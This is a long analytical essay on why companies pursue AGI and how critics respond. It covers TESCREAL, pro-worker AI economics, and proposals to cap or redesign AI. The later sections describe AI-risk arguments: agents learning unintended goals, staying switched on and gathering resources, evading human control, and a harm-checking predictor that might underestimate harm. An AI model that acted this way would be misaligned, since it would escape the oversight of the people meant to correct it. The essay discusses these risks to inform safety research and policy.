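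Barkett argues that the shared pattern comes at least partly from the two companies' position, and would therefore outlast their current leaders. Two texts are weak evidence for that. Barkett accepts that imitation or common market pressures may explain some of the similarity, and proposes looking at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Shared history may also explain some of it, since Amodei and his co-founders all came from OpenAI. A comparison with what the heads of drug companies or railways write would help show whether the pattern is common among ambitious businesses in general.

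A close reading also can't establish whether Altman and Amodei were sincere or whether anyone believed them. Barkett acknowledges the second limit, describing the essays as attempts to establish a vision that may or may not have succeeded. That limit matters for the study's most ambitious idea, that the essays help create the authority the two men seem to speak with. Testing this idea would require finding out whether legislators and journalists deferred to them more after reading the essays.

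### The people who believe it

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* about OpenAI, doesn't think money alone explains the pursuit of AGI. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, she describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley. The "boomers" expect AGI to bring utopia, and the "doomers" expect it to destroy humanity. Both groups think AGI is coming soon and conclude that they had better control it themselves, according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

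In Hao's reporting, belief and interest are hard to separate. She told Big Think that Altman uses a quasi-religious sense of purpose to align OpenAI's staff, so the belief is useful to the company whether or not he shares it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she says it is really hard to tell what Altman believes.

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres have given the best-known account of where the beliefs came from. Their 2024 paper, which also contains the argument that nobody can properly test a system meant for everything, groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

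- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will begin to improve itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
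- Rationalism is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to help people reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and reason to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres treat these as one bundle because the same people have been involved in several of them. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists. Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the term AGI, also wrote a Cosmist manifesto.

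Longtermism gives the clearest reason for caring so much about AGI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, explains the reasoning. By one estimate, the part of the universe that humans could reach might hold 10^58 future people. An action that raised the chance of that future by only one part in 10^40 would then have an expected gain of 10^18 lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. On this arithmetic, almost anything that affects whether AGI goes well matters more than the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today. Like Schmidt's argument about the climate, this reasoning compares a present harm with a future benefit so close to unlimited that the harm is bound to look small.

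### The claimed descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. The first eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and other people to have fewer, so that a trait such as intelligence would become more common over generations. Some also hoped to create something better than humanity. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

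From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people directly, within a single generation. Modern transhumanism took shape around such technologies in the late 1980s. Its supporters generally wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, so people call it liberal eugenics, though Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice. AGI then appears as another way to produce superior beings, by redesigning people or replacing them. Gebru had expected AGI's connection to eugenics to be faint and was surprised by how direct it was in Goertzel's writing.

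The evidence for Gebru and Torres's three claims is uneven. The first, that eugenics and transhumanism are historically linked, is well established. The second is that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. Torres has collected examples, such as leading longtermists who cite Charles Murray's work approvingly, but these can't show how common the attitudes are. The third claim, that these attitudes result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups, needs the most support. The image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, for instance, could have resulted from careless data collection and testing by people unfamiliar with ideologies such as Cosmism.

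The ambition to build a general machine is also older than most of the seven movements in the bundle. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955, decades before modern transhumanism became a movement. Gebru replies that AI has always had eugenic undertones, which others have written about in the work of the field's founders. Even so, the seven movements can explain only why the ambition came back in the 2000s, after most researchers had turned to narrower problems.

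The evidence about that revival is better. Gebru points to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a member of the bundle, and to Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as early funders. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others started OpenAI because they worried about one company controlling AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff became dissatisfied with it and left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. Gebru said in 2023 that most of Anthropic's money had come from him. Amazon alone has since invested many times as much as he did. The movements therefore helped start the laboratories, but they do not supply most of the money now.

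### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

One reply is that the origin of an idea doesn't settle its merit. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which a hospital can use to study a new drug without endorsing his other views. Bristow and colleagues argue that research communities can have objectionable origins and develop in valuable directions, or the reverse. They recommend separating the broad concept of AI safety, which almost everybody supports, from a particular version that assumes AGI has a grand role in human history. This would let people reject that version while still supporting AI safety.

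Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objects that the label "TESCREAL" groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present knowledge, so he wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the two share some unusual assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, and that an outsider might find a name for these helpful, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But you can't tell whether people will try to build AI or ban it from their expectation that it will transform the world, any more than you can tell how they will vote from their belief in elections.

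Gebru argues that visions of utopia and apocalypse both present AGI as the most important thing in the world and its believers as humanity's guardians. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic gives her some support, since in both cases worry about other people's AI led to a new company building more of it. But Yudkowsky, who shares that worry, has spent years trying to persuade people to stop. Anyone who counts his opposition as part of the drive to build AGI would need to explain what would count as opposing it.

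Brennan also denies that longtermists act on the extreme arithmetic. Most philosophers in these movements regard arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved, and the people who devote their careers to AI risk generally think the danger is large and close. If they are right, someone who cares only about people alive today should worry too. On this view, Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Brennan then criticises Torres for having called for a complete halt to technological innovation, which would be disastrous for people who depend on ventilators or modern medicines. However, Torres's politics don't settle whether the history is right, just as Huxley's don't settle whether AGI is worth building.

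Critics on the political left have also objected. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discuss the label in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), have compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory, and argue that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each movement. The paper makes more cautious claims than some of its supporters do. According to Globaia's summary of it, not everyone associated with the movements holds all their views, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them.

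### Cases that help to separate the two explanations

If interest were the main reason for pursuing AGI, companies would take up the goal when it became profitable, whereas people motivated mainly by belief would pursue it earlier and sometimes accept losses for its sake.

DeepMind's early history fits belief better than commercial interest. In 2010 few researchers took AGI seriously, there was no product to sell, and Demis Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence confused the investors who heard it. Someone who mainly wanted to get rich could have chosen a plan that was easier to explain to investors. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, so the movements supplied an early investor when ordinary ones weren't interested. Commercial interest came later, when Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

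Meta, by contrast, had run a large AI laboratory for a decade, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked the term AGI. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue general intelligence in January 2024, just over a year after ChatGPT had shown that there was a market. Hanna and Bender note that he admitted having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. He gave practical reasons, saying that Meta's future products would need general intelligence and that the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. The second reason depends on researchers' beliefs, since pursuing AGI helps a company recruit them only if they find it exciting.

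Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits the Chinese laboratories well. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, so he had no need to promise AGI to outside investors, yet he made it the company's goal. He seems to believe in it, but nothing obvious connects that belief to an Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and scientific curiosity would be enough to explain it. Alibaba resembles Meta more closely. When its chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of superintelligence in September 2025, he also announced more spending on AI, and the company's Hong Kong shares rose by about 9% that day.

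Anthropic's founders are the hardest case to judge. They left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, have warned of catastrophe for years, and have pledged to give away most of their shares. But their stock would lose much of its value if AI development stopped. O'Sullivan dismisses the company's stance as "elaborate safety theatre", but he gives little evidence that the founders don't mean it. It's hard to tell, because their belief that others would build AGI anyway leads to the same decisions as a desire for profit would. Supporting an internationally enforced pause requires little sacrifice while nobody can enforce one. A real test would be whether they supported a workable agreement between governments that would badly hurt Anthropic's share price.

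Something like that test happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman had ties to effective altruism. Most employees had shares they expected to sell soon at a high price, and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake. The directors said they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, so the dispute was not simply about AGI. Altman had also told the Senate that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Still, O'Sullivan reasonably concludes that the side with the money decided the outcome.

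These cases suggest that belief does much to explain who started the race, when general-purpose AI looked like a poor investment, and that interest explains why much larger companies joined and why the race is now so hard to stop. Belief still matters inside the companies because it attracts talented people and persuades them that the work is urgent.

### What each explanation implies about remedies

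If the problem is the builders' interests, replacing Altman or Zuckerberg would change little, because their successors would face the same incentives. Governments would have to change those incentives. They could make companies pay the full cost of their electricity and of the harm their products do, enforce competition law, and punish companies that mislead investors about how close AGI is. O'Sullivan wants some computing power to be publicly or cooperatively owned, and wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it.

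These measures would do less to discourage people who would build AGI at a loss. OpenAI adopted its mission as a charity with no shareholders, so removing the profit motive doesn't necessarily remove the goal. If belief is the problem, the remedy is to argue with the ideas and bring in people who don't share them. Belief can also help critics, since people who sincerely fear AGI may support limits that a purely commercial company would resist. Gebru dismisses this argument, noting that Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on AI and started a new AI company the same year.

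Barkett thinks that disclosure rules alone would be too weak, and wants public forums that treat the direction of AI as a series of choices and make companies argue openly for their commercial interests. Anthropic had to make something like that open argument when it listed its shares, and its prospectus is much franker about money and control than *Machines of Loving Grace*, but a prospectus is written for people who might buy the stock. The AI Now Institute is more concerned with nurses, who know what goes wrong on a ward and have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. Nurses can tell a hospital which parts of their job they would like help with, whatever the system's builders believe about the future.

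## The case for AI that complements people and spreads control

Several economists think developers should put far more effort into complementary AI, meaning AI designed to make people's work more valuable instead of replacing it. A nurse who wants help with part of her job, for example, isn't asking for a machine that could do all of it. These economists argue that technology can develop in different directions, not just faster or slower, that people can choose the direction, and that aiming for human-like generality is a bad choice.

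### How a tool changes what a worker is worth

The best-known of these economists is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) begin *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* by asking why some work pays well. An American air traffic controller earns about $145,000 a year and a school crossing guard about $40,000, though both prevent collisions. Almost anyone can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training. Expertise raises pay when a job requires it and few people have it, so a new tool can change pay by changing either condition.

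Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such exact instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repairs, so airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, which helps them fix rarer faults, but junior mechanics may then compete for their seniors' work. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field so new that it has few workers to displace. Only the spacecraft tool is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates new tasks that need human expertise.

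More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. According to *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), new tasks roughly made up for the ones machines took over between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of income held steady. Machines then took over tasks faster while new ones appeared more slowly, and workers' share fell. The contrast suggests that the balance between lost and new tasks isn't fixed. It doesn't show how much of the change was deliberate, and Siddarth and colleagues also blame weaker regulation and the growing market power of large companies.

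In July 2026 Acemoglu published "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", an essay in which he asks for the discussion to shift from AGI to what he calls pro-worker AI. His reasoning, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), is that people and AI are good at different things. People learn from a few examples, from experiment and from one another, while AI finds patterns in more data than anyone could read. He argues that it makes more sense to combine such different abilities than to make one imitate the other.

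Acemoglu also thinks that replacing people is harder than it looks. Since injuring his arms in 1997, he has dictated his work using a program that was already about 95% accurate then. He expected it to improve enormously, but he finds today's version only slightly better than the one he had in 2000. The company that made it changed hands several times, and its later owners cared more about hospitals and businesses than about ordinary users. Even a 1% error rate means proofreading every email. A tool that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis.

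This part of the case depends on how good AI is. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He reasoned that AI would be able to automate about a fifth of the work in the American economy by 2030, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that within the decade. He now says that models have improved much faster than he expected, though he still sees few applications that could transform production. If AI becomes reliable enough to do whole jobs, the practical argument for keeping people involved will weaken, but the argument about who gains from replacing them will still apply.

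### The Turing trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes that second argument. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if people can't tell its answers from a person's. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the proposal encouraged generations of researchers to copy human abilities, and that their success would leave most people with little power over their economic future.

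Most of the knowledge needed to run a business has always been in people's heads. No single person knows enough to run even a medium-sized company alone, and employees take what they know with them when they leave. Employers therefore have to pay their staff and listen to them. But once knowledge is in a machine, a company can own it and do without the people who used to supply it.

A government could tax the owners and share the money out, as some AI executives propose. But Brynjolfsson thinks people whom nobody needs for production would be in a weak position if the owners later decided to stop paying. Wealth also buys political influence, so the majority might be trapped, with no way to recover what they had lost. This risk is serious but not certain, since pensioners produce little and still do well in many democracies because they vote. It is much harder to know how well voting would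 protect people if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

Brynjolfsson adds that imitating human work isn't very ambitious. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones. This is a good objection to copying existing jobs, but it doesn't address the best version of the builders' case. Dario Amodei wants his virtual biologist to discover what no human biologist has discovered, so the disagreement there is over whether people should direct it.

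### Ten workers and two tools

A small example shows why a firm might not care which kind of tool it buys. Suppose ten workers each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year and earn $60,000. The firm has no other costs, so it makes a $400,000 profit. It can buy one of two AI tools, each costing $140,000 a year. The replacement tool does the work of four people and leaves output unchanged. The complementary tool makes all ten workers 30% more productive. Assume the firm can sell the extra goods at the old price, and that it raises pay by 10% because it now loses more when a worker leaves.

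| | Before | Replacement tool | Complementary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Output | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Total wages | $600,000 | $360,000 | $660,000 |
| Cost of the tool | none | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Profit | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Workers' share of output | 60% | 36% | 51% |
| Owners' share of output | 40% | 50% | 38% |

The owners make $500,000 either way. The complementary tool produces $300,000 more, and all of that difference goes to the workers. (This overstates the gain to society, because the four people who lose their jobs under the replacement tool may find others. If each of them went on to produce $75,000 elsewhere, total output would be the same in both cases.)

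The firm has no financial reason to prefer the complementary tool. Its accounts leave out the four workers' lost pay, the taxes they no longer owe and the effects on the town where they live. Replacement also has practical advantages. To benefit from the complementary tool, the firm has to sell 30% more goods, and cutting prices by just under 8% to do so would erase the whole gain in profit. Brynjolfsson observes that managers often find it easier to cut costs than to expand a market.

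Taxes can also favor replacement. A payroll tax of 10% of wages would cost the employer $66,000 with the complementary tool and $36,000 with the replacement tool, making replacement $30,000 more profitable. The actual bias may be large. According to Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, Acemoglu says that American firms get a 20–25% cost advantage from automating even when a machine and a worker would otherwise cost about the same.

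Acemoglu and colleagues explain how a firm can profit from replacing workers even when doing so makes the economy poorer. Workers who are essential to a successful product can often earn more than they could anywhere else, and economists call the difference a rent. Suppose the four workers would produce and earn only $30,000 each in another job. The firm spends $140,000 on the tool and saves $240,000 in wages, so it gains $100,000. The workers lose $120,000 in total, so the firm and the workers together are $20,000 worse off.

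The example also implies that the more of the gain workers can claim, the more reason owners have to replace them. This is awkward for people who want complementary AI because it strengthens workers. If the firm could avoid the 10% pay rise, the complementary tool would bring a profit of $560,000 and the owners would clearly prefer it.

### Why the market may build too few such tools

Acemoglu thinks that businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and that technology companies then see those plans and build more automation. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) quotes him on this loop and on business models that depend on advertising and on selling software to corporations. A start-up that hopes to be bought by one of the big companies has good reason to copy them.

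Belief in AGI makes this worse. Someone who expects a machine to outdo every electrician within a few years won't spend those years building a better tool for electricians. MIT Sloan reported that Acemoglu called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI". He and his colleagues doubt that AGI is close but don't rule it out, and they think it foolish to plan for only one future.

They also admit that no authoritative figures exist on how much AI investment goes into replacing people. Their claim that the market builds too few complementary tools therefore rests on anecdotes and on their account of the incentives. That account is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how large the shortage is.

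Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. Governments could tax labour and capital more equally, enforce competition law, and use their spending on schools and health care to create demand for tools that help teachers and nurses. They could also fund research into how people and AI work well together, since some combinations do worse than either alone. Other proposals include paying people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and relaxing licensing rules so that a nurse with a good tool can do some of a doctor's work. In his July essay, Acemoglu adds a tax on digital advertising and a market for high-quality data from experts.

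Governments have steered hospital technology before. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in under a decade. This shows that subsidies can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials will choose the right one.

### Whether the goal itself centralises control

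Siddarth and colleagues, who include Acemoglu, go further than either economic argument. They say the leading laboratories share three commitments: to match and surpass people, to build machines that work without them, and, as a result, to concentrate decision-making among a few people. If success means a machine that does everything by itself, developers will put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible in making it. Their example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. By their rough estimate, this was as much money per employee as the Soviet Union's central planning agency directed in 1975.

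That is nearly $7 million for each OpenAI employee. Anthropic, with about 5,300 people, owes its suppliers about $70 billion in the year after September 2026, or more than $13 million per employee. The concentration has clearly lasted, but the goal may not be its cause. Training a large model is expensive whatever its purpose, and a company that wanted only to help teachers might need one too.

Narrow tools can also centralise control. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest use an AI assistant to guide cleaners through their work. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools use much the same technology, and admit that an employer might one day find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

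Siddarth and colleagues instead favour plurality, in which many groups develop different technologies for different purposes. They point to Wikipedia, the internet and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. They consider the techniques behind today's AI useful, but want funders to support many ways for people to work together through computers, and to stop treating general intelligence as the one problem whose solution will solve the others.

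### The post-growth argument

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economic system as a whole in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. Their title adapts "the alignment problem", AI researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI behave as people intend. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy in which companies build it doesn't.

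They worry partly that efficiency can increase consumption. If AI halved the energy needed to make each product and factories then made three times as many, energy use would rise by half. They therefore want fixed caps on resources, possibly including data centres' energy use, because a cap still holds when efficiency improves. They also prefer specialised, human-directed tools to agents that act alone, and would put AI companies under public or cooperative ownership.

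O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using two estimates of how easily machines could do them. On the 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. On the 2023 estimates, which take language models into account, that relationship weakened or even reversed. This is some evidence that AI could now replace teachers and therapists, as well as people in jobs they like less.

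The weakest step in the argument is the claim that building AGI in a growing economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A company that wants more revenue can still train its model to decline harmful requests, so the model doesn't necessarily take on the company's goal. The claim about competition is stronger, and fits the builders' explanation that they can't slow down alone. But even without the pursuit of growth, military rivalry would give governments a reason to want powerful AI. Acemoglu's proposals don't depend on this argument, since he expects complementary AI to raise productivity.

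### Objections to choosing a direction

The most obvious reply is that general models already help people do their jobs. Several of the examples in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* depend on them. Schneider Electric built its assistant for electricians and engineers on a large language model, and engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. The cleaners' assistant also uses a language model. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that complementary AI is a different way of using AI, not a separate technology. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the aim of building general agents that work without people than against general models.

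Another difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict which tools will help workers. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, sees a paradox in making expertise both more widespread and more valuable, since its value comes partly from scarcity. Acemoglu and colleagues are wary of tools that let less expert workers do experts' jobs, because the experts may lose income. Gans replies that education does the same thing. When only a few people could read, reading paid well, yet nobody thinks universal schooling was bad for workers.

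The same tool can also complement one person's work and replace another's, as when a tile importer uses a chatbot instead of a translator to read her supplier's invoices. Gans and two colleagues write that "one person's substitute is another's complement", as quoted in You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*. Brynjolfsson acknowledges that the distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory, so he prefers tax changes and broad support for training to rules about particular technologies.

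Cheap automation also benefits customers, most of whom are workers. Ride-hailing apps made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets almost worthless, and American taxi drivers and chauffeurs went from earning 67% of the average income in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But passengers gained, and so did many people who could now find work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge all this and still don't call the apps pro-worker, so a technology's being "pro-worker" is a different test from its being "good for society". A patient who could get a correct diagnosis for almost nothing might reasonably care more about whether the technology is good for society.

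Governments may also steer badly. According to Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated*, The Economist has criticised Acemoglu's preference for public steering for resting on dubious assumptions. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, Noah Smith objects that the historical cases in Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* don't show technologists inventing the wrong things and hurting workers. Acemoglu has also proposed confining AI to safe uses. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) worries that this would leave experimentation to a few. He thinks most people would never have used AI if governments had taken that approach from the start.

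Acemoglu agrees that no regulator can determine exactly how AI will develop, but says democratic institutions should still influence its direction. Acemoglu and colleagues recognise that public money can protect bad ideas from competition, and suggest prizes that many teams could compete for. Gans dismisses their nine policies as a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a bias in the market. That criticism is fair for some of them, such as building AI expertise in government, but not for the tax proposal, which addresses a specific bias. If the government taxed the profits of the firm with ten workers instead of its wages, the $30,000 advantage of replacing four of them would disappear, and no official would have to decide which tool the firm should buy.

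## The case that general AI would be too dangerous to build now

Daron Acemoglu doubts that AGI is close, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The economists' arguments would mostly apply even if general AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Many of the other signatories worry that it wouldn't. They largely accept the builders' forecasts that AI will outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, perhaps within a few years. They conclude that the builders should stop because they think nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

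### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, sets out this position in detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps without much oversight, general if it can do tasks that nobody trained it for, and intelligent if it performs as well as human experts. People combine all three, so a machine that did the same could replace them outright.

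A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. A brilliant chatbot that only answers questions relies on people to act on its answers. A weak assistant may pursue a bad plan, but people can usually see what it is doing and stop it. Such systems can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, unlike a pet tiger.

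Aguirre thinks a system with all three properties would not stay at human level for long, because rival companies would keep improving it and it could help to improve itself. He compares controlling such a system to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than you do. With superintelligence, he says, the gap would be wider still, like that between General Motors and a fern nominally in charge of it. He says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". That is too strong, because the fern analogy assumes the company is already running at full speed, whereas an owner who can't follow a machine's reasoning can still limit what it does, for example by refusing to give it a bank account.

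Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Even if a developer leaves autonomy out, a customer can add it without a new model by connecting a chatbot to other software and telling it to keep working until it reaches a goal.

### The limits Aguirre proposes

Aguirre wants governments to start by requiring developers to report any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, the level at which EU law presumes that a model is among the most capable. Governments would then forbid anyone to use more than 10^27 operations for training, or more than 10^20 a second to run a system. When he wrote, no company had trained a model that exceeded the training cap. One firm makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and another manufactures most of those chips, so governments could enforce the caps through very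 few companies. Manufacturers could even design chips to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission.

Below the cap, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties a system had. A tumour detector, strong only in intelligence, might need a safety case (a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low) before release. The developer of an expert-level chatbot would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. An agent able to run any business would need government approval before training, and an off switch that nobody could remove.

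Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as passive only if it stayed passive after modest modification, and many chatbots would not.

The cap would not work for long unless governments kept lowering it. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^27-operation model with about a tenth of the computation after two and a half years. He thinks the cap would still provide valuable time, but it requires the United States and China each to decide that they don't want superintelligence.

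### An AI that predicts and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to design AI without autonomy from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its developers would train it to explain what people say and do, rather than to imitate or please them.

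Bengio and colleagues think the usual ways of training agents are dangerous. Developers may describe a goal badly, or an agent may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and gaining resources would usually help the agent reach it. They can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue that not knowing the odds is a reason for caution when the possible harm is this severe.

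Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments and could check the actions of other AI systems. If an agent running a tile business wanted to pay an unfamiliar supplier, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the payment would go through only if the probability was low enough. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on the project, say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

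*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, gives a formal argument that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. If a predictor were used to check actions for harm, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to let a harmful action through. Training would not reward that pattern, and very few of the possible starting networks would already have it. The proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are. LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, presents the result as a fundamental shift in how to build safe AI in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

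The proof is about goals that might arise inside the predictor. Someone could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to bring about a certain result and having a simple program carry out each answer. Even without an agent, an honest predictor could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not it obeys its user. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. The Scientist AI design might be better at preventing the system from having bad goals of its own than at preventing its owner from using it for harm.

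### Two conditions for lifting a ban

Bengio was among the first to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. They include five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

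The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second would let the public refuse a machine that every expert considered safe. The statement doesn't say who would decide when either condition had been met, or whether the public means Americans or everyone.

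Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition is close to what Aguirre calls full AGI, so the prohibition could apply earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The institute also polled Americans and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he counted everyone outside the 5%, his figure includes people who are unsure or want only light regulation. The 64% is better evidence of support for the statement, although it comes from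 an organisation that campaigns for the ban.

### Why the two groups of critics distrust each other

Critics who call AGI a myth, such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, oppose many of the same projects for nearly the opposite reason. They often suspect that warnings of extinction work as advertising for the companies. For example, the institute's announcement reports that leading experts expect superintelligence within ten years, which an investor could take as a reason to buy shares.

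People who fear AGI have grounds for the opposite suspicion, that calling it a myth helps the companies building it. If AGI is coming, a legislator who believes it is a myth has no reason to cap computation, and the companies can carry on. Nielsen says the objection from people who treat superintelligence as a "glorified LLM" (large language model) is common but not worth arguing with.

Both suspicions could be justified, because a true warning can raise a company's share price and an honest sceptic can delay a helpful law. The two groups differ less in their proposals than in their forecasts. Strict liability could deter a catastrophe and also compensate a patient misdiagnosed by an AI system. Aguirre also wants public ownership of some AI and payment for people whose data companies use. But people who don't think superintelligence is possible have little reason to want a treaty against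 it.

### Who gains from waiting

Aguirre accepts that postponing AGI would delay cures and that this is a real loss. But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still benefit. The longer the wait, the more people would miss out, and old people are the most likely to.

In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. AGI could arrive in 3 years with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or in 15 years with a 5% chance. In either case, if it doesn't kill everyone, it has a 20% chance of curing all illness, including ageing. Mironov thinks a selfish 30-year-old should prefer to wait, while a selfish 75-year-old might not.

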